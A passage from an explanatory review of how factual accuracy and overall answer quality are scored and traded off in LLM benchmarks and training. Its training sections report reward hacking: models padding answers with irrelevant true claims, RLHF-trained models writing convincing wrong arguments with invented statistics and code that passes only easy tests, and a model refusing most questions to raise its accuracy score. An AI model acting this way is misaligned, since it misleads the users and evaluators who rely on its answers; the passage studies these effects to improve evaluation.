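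The first level of the rubric describes the content, which can include single facts, lists that must be complete, lists from which a few items are enough, ordered processes, and relationships between things. Each part is critical, valuable or merely helpful background. Fixed rules then turn this description into about 15 simple checks per question. For example, a critical list of seven possible dishes becomes one critical check that the answer names at least two, plus a valuable check for each dish. A process becomes a check for each step and another for the order.

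A model judge marks each check as met (M), partly met (H), missing (N) or contradicted (C). The score for each level of importance is

s = (M + 0.5H − 2C) / (M + H + N + 2C)

where each letter stands for the number of checks with that mark. The final score is 0.6 times the critical score, plus 0.3 times the valuable score, plus 0.1 times the background score. The formula makes a false statement cost more than silence. An answer that meets five of six checks and contradicts the sixth scores 3/7, or 0.43, while one that meets only three and leaves out the other three scores 0.50.

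The penalty changes which systems look best. Qwen3-VL 235B met 39.4% of all checks and GPT-4o met 29.7%, but Qwen contradicted 8.7% and GPT-4o only 3.4%. GPT-4o therefore scored slightly higher, at 34.2 to Qwen's 33.0. If a contradiction counted as −1 instead of −2, Qwen would lead by 37 to 33 when all checks are pooled without importance weights. The value of −2 is a judgement about how much an error should count, as w is in an average.

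Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.7 out of 100, the highest of 14 models. It lost most of its credit through omissions, leaving 29.2% of the checks unmet without contradicting them and contradicting 4.1%. Some omissions happened because it failed to recognize what was in the picture. Its score rose to 73.7 when the question named the subject in words.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, as judges, ranked all 14 models in the same order, and neither favoured its own answers. But Gemini also drafted the rubrics. If it left a fact out of a rubric, it may also leave that fact out of its own answer. Changing the judge can't reveal this because all the judges used the same rubrics. GAMUT also penalizes only errors that contradict a check. When a question asks for dishes containing an ingredient, for example, naming a dish outside the list doesn't change the score, even if the dish lacks the ingredient.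 An answer could add several invented details and keep its score, so GAMUT can complement a measure of factual precision but can't replace it.

### Two tests that an answer must pass

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, requires an answer to pass separate tests of accuracy and helpfulness. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 tasks in which a model must answer a request using only a supplied document. Model judges first check whether the document supports every factual claim in the answer, and an answer with any unsupported claim fails. They then check whether the answer addresses the request. The final score is the share of answers that pass both tests.

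The second test is necessary because the first strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims passes 90% of the time, and one with 40 claims passes only 67% of the time. A model could do well on the first test by writing almost nothing. In one example, the request is to explain why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. An answer that says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue is disqualified because, although true, it is useless.

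Disqualification lowered scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points in the first results. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. Their scores were too close before and after for the change in order to mean much. Jacovi and colleagues disqualified an answer only if all three judges agreed, to remove only the worst answers. The judges were not good at this task. On 450 labelled answers, they were right 67% to 70% of the time, while always choosing the more common label would have been right 67% of the time.

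When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the leaderboard, the top score was 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, which keeps the tasks and both tests but uses newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro led this version in December 2025 with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%) and GPT-5 (69.6%). By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

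The judges had changed, so the lower scores don't mean that models got worse. The new judges still make many mistakes. Their published error rates on 320 labelled answers imply that GPT-5 caught about two thirds of the answers with unsupported content but wrongly rejected 27% of the good ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half and wrongly rejected 17%.

FACTS Multimodal, a related benchmark for questions about images, applies a strict double test in which an answer must cover the essential facts and contain no contradictions. One description of an alphabet mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the color of the artist's signature as white, when it was black according to the reference. That verdict is right for some purposes, but most readers of such a description would hardly care about the error.

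### Adding and subtracting points in HealthBench

HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, lets physicians set the price of each error separately. They write criteria for each conversation and give each one between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the calculation. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the benchmark divides the points earned by the total available from the positive criteria:

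score = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ (positive wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A negative criterion describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses points. The benchmark averages the scores over all conversations and limits the average to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the criteria give 10 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 5 for asking about other medicines and 5 for plain language, and take off 8 for a wrong dose. An answer that earns all 20 points but gives a wrong dose scores (20 − 8) / 20, or 0.60. One that leaves out the question about other medicines but has no errors scores 0.75. The physicians could take off less for a minor error in another conversation, whereas a single weight in an average would apply to every conversation.

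The scheme still has some of the faults of an average. If the positive criteria were worth 80 points, the wrong dose would lower the score by only 0.10. An error also has no effect on the score unless a criterion covers it. Negative criteria can also confuse the judge, so the instructions reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) explain that a good answer should get "false" for a criterion that describes a fault.

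*PRBench* (2025) extends the format beyond medicine, with weighted positive and negative criteria for law and finance. One negative criterion applies when an answer discusses a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question, the kind of padding that helped C under F1@20.

Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leaves scores unchanged at 2,000 characters. For every 500 characters above that, it subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer test of clinical work. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rates.

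| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | **58.7** | 57.0 | 62.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | **58.3** | **68.2** | **64.7** |

The adjustment moved GPT-6 Astra from third to first on HealthBench but left it first on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is close to the point where random noise hides differences between the best models, and recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress.

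Becker's Physician Leadership, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, reports that physicians' answers scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 outside it. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access. But the total score doesn't distinguish harmful advice from a short answer that skips some of the listed points, so the physicians' lower score isn't evidence that they made more errors.

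### Counting accuracy twice

Combining two scores assumes that they measure different things, but an overall rating usually includes some judgement of accuracy. Suppose that Q = aP + (1 − a)S, where S stands for everything else about the answer and a is the share of the rating that depends on accuracy. The weighted average then becomes

[w + (1 − w)a]P + (1 − w)(1 − a)S

With w at 0.5 and a at 0.3, the real weight on accuracy is 0.65. A team that knew a could choose a lower w to compensate. But a depends on the raters, and the evidence on human ratings suggests it is larger for experts than for other readers.

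Raters also notice some errors more than others. Suppose an obvious error and a subtle one each lower precision by 0.05, but raters notice only the obvious one and take 0.1 off their rating. An equal-weight average of precision and rating would fall by 0.075 for the obvious error and 0.025 for the subtle one. The obvious error would lower the combined score three times as much, although the subtle one is more likely to mislead somebody.

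Adding a separate claim check to HealthBench's total would count accuracy twice, because accuracy is already one of the five qualities it covers. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists the others as completeness, awareness of context, communication and following instructions. Each criterion is labeled with the quality it tests, so researchers can leave out the accuracy criteria before adding the check. RACE doesn't score accuracy directly, so it is safer to combine with citation precision.

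Asking raters to ignore accuracy is less dependable than having them record it separately, because a rater who notices an error but has nowhere to record it may mark the answer down for something else.

Double counting can also happen within a rubric. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which tests advice about hospital patients, found a criterion that appeared twice in one case. The duplicate inflated the point total without testing anything new, and an automated step now removes duplicates.

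### One number or several

A leaderboard has to rank models, and reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each answer, even when that reward has separate parts for precision, detail and helpfulness, as in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Readers who see two scores will often combine them in their heads, with weights they never state. A published formula makes the weights public, so others can disagree with them and recalculate.

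The main argument for separate scores is that a total can hide the weakness that matters most to a particular user. The overall FACTS score averages four tests. Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 62.1. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five points higher on staying within a supplied document, so it might have been the better choice for someone who wanted contract summaries. Cheng and colleagues say that separate analysis gives the fullest picture, and they publish the four scores alongside the average.

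A single score is even riskier as a training target. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on rubrics that mostly checked whether certain content was present. Three judges who didn't use the rubrics rated the trained model's answers as more complete but worse on every other quality, including factual correctness. The training would have seemed successful from the rubric score alone.

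Publishing the separate scores with the total avoids most of these problems at little cost. It also lets readers calculate the weight at which two systems tie. If one system leads by ΔP on accuracy and the other by ΔQ on quality, that weight is

w* = ΔQ / (ΔP + ΔQ)

On FACTS Multimodal, GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 59.9%, while the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 58.8% and 67.7%. The official score counts only answers that do both, and it puts Gemini slightly ahead, at 46.9% to 44.1%. In a weighted average of the two rates, GPT-5 would come first if avoiding contradictions had a weight above 0.57. A reader who considers a contradiction twice as bad as an omission would give it a weight of 0.67 and choose GPT-5.

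## Training experiments that raise one score and measure the other

Studies of existing answers can only compare scores on the kinds of text that models already write. Training goes further by changing a model until its answers score higher. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and an update makes the high-reward answers more likely. After thousands of updates, the model may earn rewards in ways its developers never intended, which is called reward hacking.

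Training a model to raise one score is a strong test of whether two scores measure the same thing. If factual precision and overall ratings always rose together, training for one would raise the other too. If the other falls, the model has produced answers that score well on one and badly on the other. A run in which both scores rise is weaker evidence, because longer training or a different model might still produce such answers.

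### Training for approval

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in the standard way, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The resulting model then wrote several answers to each of 20,000 further instructions. The model, rather than people, scored these answers for how well they followed the instruction. The researchers used the scores to pair better answers with worse ones, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better answer in each pair.

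The table compares standard training with three alternatives. GPT-4 Turbo chose the winners on 805 general instructions. AlpacaFact consists of the 241 of those instructions that ask for facts, and FAVA consists of 141 other knowledge questions. Precision is in percent.

| Training | Biographies: precision | Biographies: supported / unsupported claims | AlpacaFact: precision | FAVA: precision | Win rate against standard |
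|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
| Standard (fine-tuning, then DPO) | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| DPO for factuality only | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | **47.9** | **25.9** / 28.5 | **48.7** | **58.9** | **51.2%** |

After standard DPO, the model beat its fine-tuned version 72.9% of the time, but its biographies became less accurate. They gained an average of 3.5 supported claims and 8.2 unsupported ones, so about 30% of the added claims were supported, compared with 44% of the original ones. However, precision, the share of claims that are supported, rose on AlpacaFact. On FAVA it fell by 1.5 points, even though the answers gained far more supported claims than unsupported ones.

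Longer answers reduce accuracy most on subjects the model has little information about. The standard model's detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew contained many errors, while its detailed biography of the well-known actor Ji Sung was mostly correct.

Training for factuality alone gave better precision and a win rate of 40.8% against the standard model, which was trained for approval. Fine-tuning alone won only 27.1% against the same model. Factuality training therefore made the answers better liked than fine-tuning alone did, though not as much as training for approval did.

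FLAME aims to improve both factual accuracy and overall quality. It adds training pairs in which the better answer has higher factual precision. For instructions that ask for facts, it also fine-tunes the model on the model's own earlier answers instead of human-written ones. This change was based on a pilot study with the smaller Llama 2 7B, whose biographies had 55.4% precision with retrieved passages and 39.1% without them. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the biographies written with passages to those written without them, its precision without passages fell to 23.5%, probably because it had learned to state the kind of detail it didn't know.

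People's approval can also rise without any gain in correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known correct results, so the researchers could check people's verdicts against them.

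The experiments used three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's judgements of arguments, and another was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written the text.

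| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its increase isn't due to a change in which questions the model failed. In the first row, readers ended up less accurate than they would have been by guessing at random between the two options.

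Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were consistent, and one included invented statistics that a reader found convincing. The programs written after training were harder to read but passed the tests the students wrote. One of them passed 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test a student tried.

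Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning itself was not the cause. In the formula for style and errors, training for approval lowered d, the chance that a rater notices an error. The evaluators had to judge whether an output was correct, so they weren't simply forgiving errors in text they liked.

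The programming reward was designed to copy the evaluators' habits, so the run that used Chatbot Arena votes is closer to ordinary training. The researchers didn't check the individual claims in the arguments. Evaluators given more than three minutes would probably have caught more errors.

### Training for factual precision

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer more accurately.

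1. Another model wrote 7,000 questions that resemble real requests and need factual knowledge.
2. For 3,000 of them, Llama wrote ten answers each, with its reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each question.
3. For the remaining questions, Llama wrote four answers each during reinforcement learning. A faster version of VeriScore counted the claims, and a formula turned the counts into a reward.
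4. Each update made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

With S supported claims out of T, the reward is

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·J

The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of the judge's verdict. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

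The judge is the untrained Llama model, which also writes the reference answer. Its instructions are not to check facts, which avoids counting accuracy twice.

The answer about Leon Wildes shows why rewarding precision and detail is not enough. It contains almost nothing about Wildes, but if it has 30 correct claims about immigration law, its first term is 30/31, or 0.97. A real biography with 20 supported claims out of 30 gets 20/31, or 0.65. A reward for detail widens the gap, because the off-topic answer also has more supported claims.

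Even the judge's verdict wouldn't reverse this order, because Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, which would raise the biography only to 0.75. The verdict matters when the answers to a question have similar precision, which is probably common among four attempts by the same model.

The researchers trained the model with different combinations of the three terms. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o chose between each trained model's answers and the untrained model's.

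| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | **10.1** | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | **74.5%** | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | **54.4%** |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | **44.2** | 17.0 | 45.7% |

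Training with precision as the only reward produced answers with more supported claims and fewer than half as many unsupported ones, yet GPT-4o preferred the untrained model. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. F1@K would not have revealed the problem, since it combines the same two counts.

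Replacing the detail term with the judge's verdict lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points, compared with rewarding precision alone. Chen and colleagues adopted this version. Giving detail a large weight brought the problem back even with the judge in the reward, because the model could again earn more by adding claims than by getting a better verdict.

A comparison with DPO also shows that two models can be almost equally precise but differ in how often a judge prefers them. The researchers used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers that were similar in length but differed in precision. It reached 67.8% precision, practically the same as the adopted version, but won only 37.8% of its comparisons, more than 16 points below the adopted version's win rate.

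The adopted version's win rate also varied by question set, from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on Factory-Hard. Factory-Hard had the largest gain in precision, from 22.2% to 54.8%, and the only win rate below 50%.

In one example, the untrained model answered a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York with a made-up founder and a made-up number of emergency visits. The trained model left out both and added the hospital's address. Readers would presumably welcome this change, but the study had no human participants. The researchers used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final precision score, with a different underlying model for each. This guards against quirks of one model but not against faults in the method, such as giving credit for irrelevant claims.

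### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the count of claims with a single yes-or-no check. Its method, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), retrieves passages related to the answer and has a model compare them with the whole answer. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

Padding an answer doesn't increase the all-or-nothing reward. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which 12 are supported and one contradicts a retrieved passage. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims would raise S / (T + 1) from 0.57 to 0.71, but the all-or-nothing reward would stay at 0 because the contradiction would remain.

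Leaving out doubtful claims makes an answer more likely to earn the reward. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the passages, an answer with 30 claims earns the reward 21% of the time and one with 14 claims earns it 49% of the time. Dropping a claim with a 30% chance of being contradicted improves an answer's chances far more than dropping one with a 1% chance, so the reward mainly discourages doubtful claims.

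But the rule, taken to its limit, would favour an answer with no claims. The researchers countered this with a penalty that grows as the trained model's text becomes less probable under the original model. When they made the penalty too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3. "Unsupported" is the average share of claims that are unsupported in biographies and in answers about other subjects users ask chatbots about. AlpacaEval is a win rate from a model judge, adjusted for length.

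| Reward | Qwen3-8B: unsupported | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B: unsupported | Qwen3-4B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 66.2% | 41.7 |
| Model judge's score | 65.4% | **55.0** | 68.1% | 42.3 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 46.9% | 38.4 |
| Binary RAR | **37.5%** | 53.9 | **37.7%** | **43.0** |

Binary RAR removed more unsupported claims than the other methods and kept the AlpacaEval score within about a point of its starting value. On biographies, the 8B model learned to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. It went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

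Training on a judge's score made answers slightly less accurate, but it barely raised AlpacaEval scores, so it is a poor test of what happens to accuracy when approval does improve. In a more informative single example, the researchers corrected the factual error in an answer, and the judge raised its score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The VeriScore row fits the earlier finding that precision alone lowers quality. The description of this baseline doesn't mention a judge term, so the row isn't a fair test of the reward that Chen and colleagues adopted. Binary RAR's stable quality is also partly due to a stopping rule. Chen, Asai and colleagues ended training if a model lost more than 10% on any quality benchmark, including AlpacaEval. Yet the VeriScore model in the table lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the team seems not to have applied the same limit to every run.

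The reward is also more lenient than the researchers' phrase "entirely factually correct" suggests, because it does not penalize claims that the passages neither confirm nor contradict. The final scores are a stricter test because they count such claims as errors, and such claims make up most of what automatic checkers label unsupported.

The researchers also tried replacing the yes-or-no verdict with the share of claims that the passages didn't contradict. Given partial credit for each such claim, the model learned to pad its answers again with correct but less relevant statements. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from judging the answer as a whole.

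### Labelling doubtful steps before answering

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, teaches a model to think freely but include in its answer only what it has marked as reliable. The method doesn't use a reward.

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning and labels the step reliable or unreliable.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps.
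4. The researchers train the model to produce the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the new versions contained only information from the original reasoning and answer. After training, Qwen3-8B's precision on five sets of questions rose from 60.2% to 70.8%. In a second stage, smaller models each wrote their own labelled reasoning and answer and learned to choose words more like those a larger model would have chosen at each point. After both stages, the 8B model's F1@K was 70.6, up from 65.6 before any training.

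There is less evidence on quality. The paper's "helpfulness" score is only the recall term in F1@K. The trained 8B model's answers were 63% shorter, and shorter answers can lower K, because K here is a median over all the models' answers. On a separate set of general chatbot questions, the trained models' answers won most comparisons for fluency, coherence and accuracy. The paper did not measure overall preference on the factual questions, where the answers became much shorter.

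The researchers also retrained models with the two rewards described above, and the results differ sharply from the originals. Qwen3-4B's precision on biographies rose from 18.1% to 53.5% in the original test of Binary RAR but fell from 26.3% to 23.2% in the retrained version. The two studies used different checkers, which could explain different levels of precision but hardly a 35-point rise in one study and a fall in the other. Llama 3.1 8B did improve by more than six points of F1@K under both rewards. A team that retrains a rival's method as a baseline may not tune it as carefully as its own, so an independent comparison is more informative.

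### Five methods repeated independently

Amatya and colleagues provided such a comparison in October 2026. They first repeated five training methods in settings as close as possible to the originals, but none reproduced in full. The five were FLAME, the method of Chen and colleagues (which they call FactGRPO), FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. FactAlign learns from labels on whole answers and on single sentences. KnowRL rewards correct short answers and gives some credit for refusing. FAITH samples several answers to estimate whether the model knows something, then puts the estimate in the prompt.

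| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography precision compared with standard training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained: F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| FactGRPO: biography precision | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
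| FAITH, without its retrieval stage: average precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

The FLAME run is the most informative, because Amatya and colleagues trained all four versions of the 70B model. Standard DPO again lowered biography precision, from 53.9 to 51.6, nearly the same drop that Lin and colleagues had reported. Precision on AlpacaFact fell slightly, whereas it had risen in the original study. FLAME again produced more accurate biographies than standard training, though by a smaller margin.

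The reproduction did not support the claim that FLAME gains this accuracy without losing overall quality. FLAME won only 37.7% of its comparisons with the standard model. Part of the shortfall was already present after fine-tuning, when the factuality-aware version won 19.3%, compared with the published 29.1%. The reproduction had to use a newer judge, somewhat different fine-tuning data and substitutes for the unreleased reward models, and it trained each version once. It therefore casts doubt on the published win rate but doesn't show which of these differences explains the gap.

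The FactGRPO run doesn't refute the method, because the average reward rose by just 0.014, too little to show what happens when it rises a lot. The run used 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

It does offer more examples like Leon Wildes. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a version trained without the judge term said that it had no information, then described what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93, and a verdict from the judge could have changed the total by at most 0.1. However, for every method that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, with FactGRPO at the low end. Such padding raises the reward, but this short run doesn't show that the reward caused any of it.

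KnowRL shows that a model's accuracy score can rise while the model becomes less useful. Its reward is 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. The released model refused 93% of 500 short questions, up from 10% before training. The number it answered correctly fell from nine to two, but its accuracy rose because the score excludes refusals.

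Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the results on common tests. Only two results, both on long answers, were significantly better than the untrained model's. FAITH had higher precision after the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, but only because fine-tuning on short answers had cut its average biography from 274 words to three. FactGRPO gained 0.017 in F1@20 on biographies after the same filter, but a slightly higher K erased this improvement.

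The researchers also scored each model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward rated the untrained model's answers above those of the FLAME-trained model, and KnowRL's reward barely distinguished its own model from the untrained one. These runs are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to transfer a training method to a new model on a small budget than of how accuracy relates to quality. The common tests also didn't include a preference comparison across all five methods, so they can't show whether any model became more or less pleasant to read.
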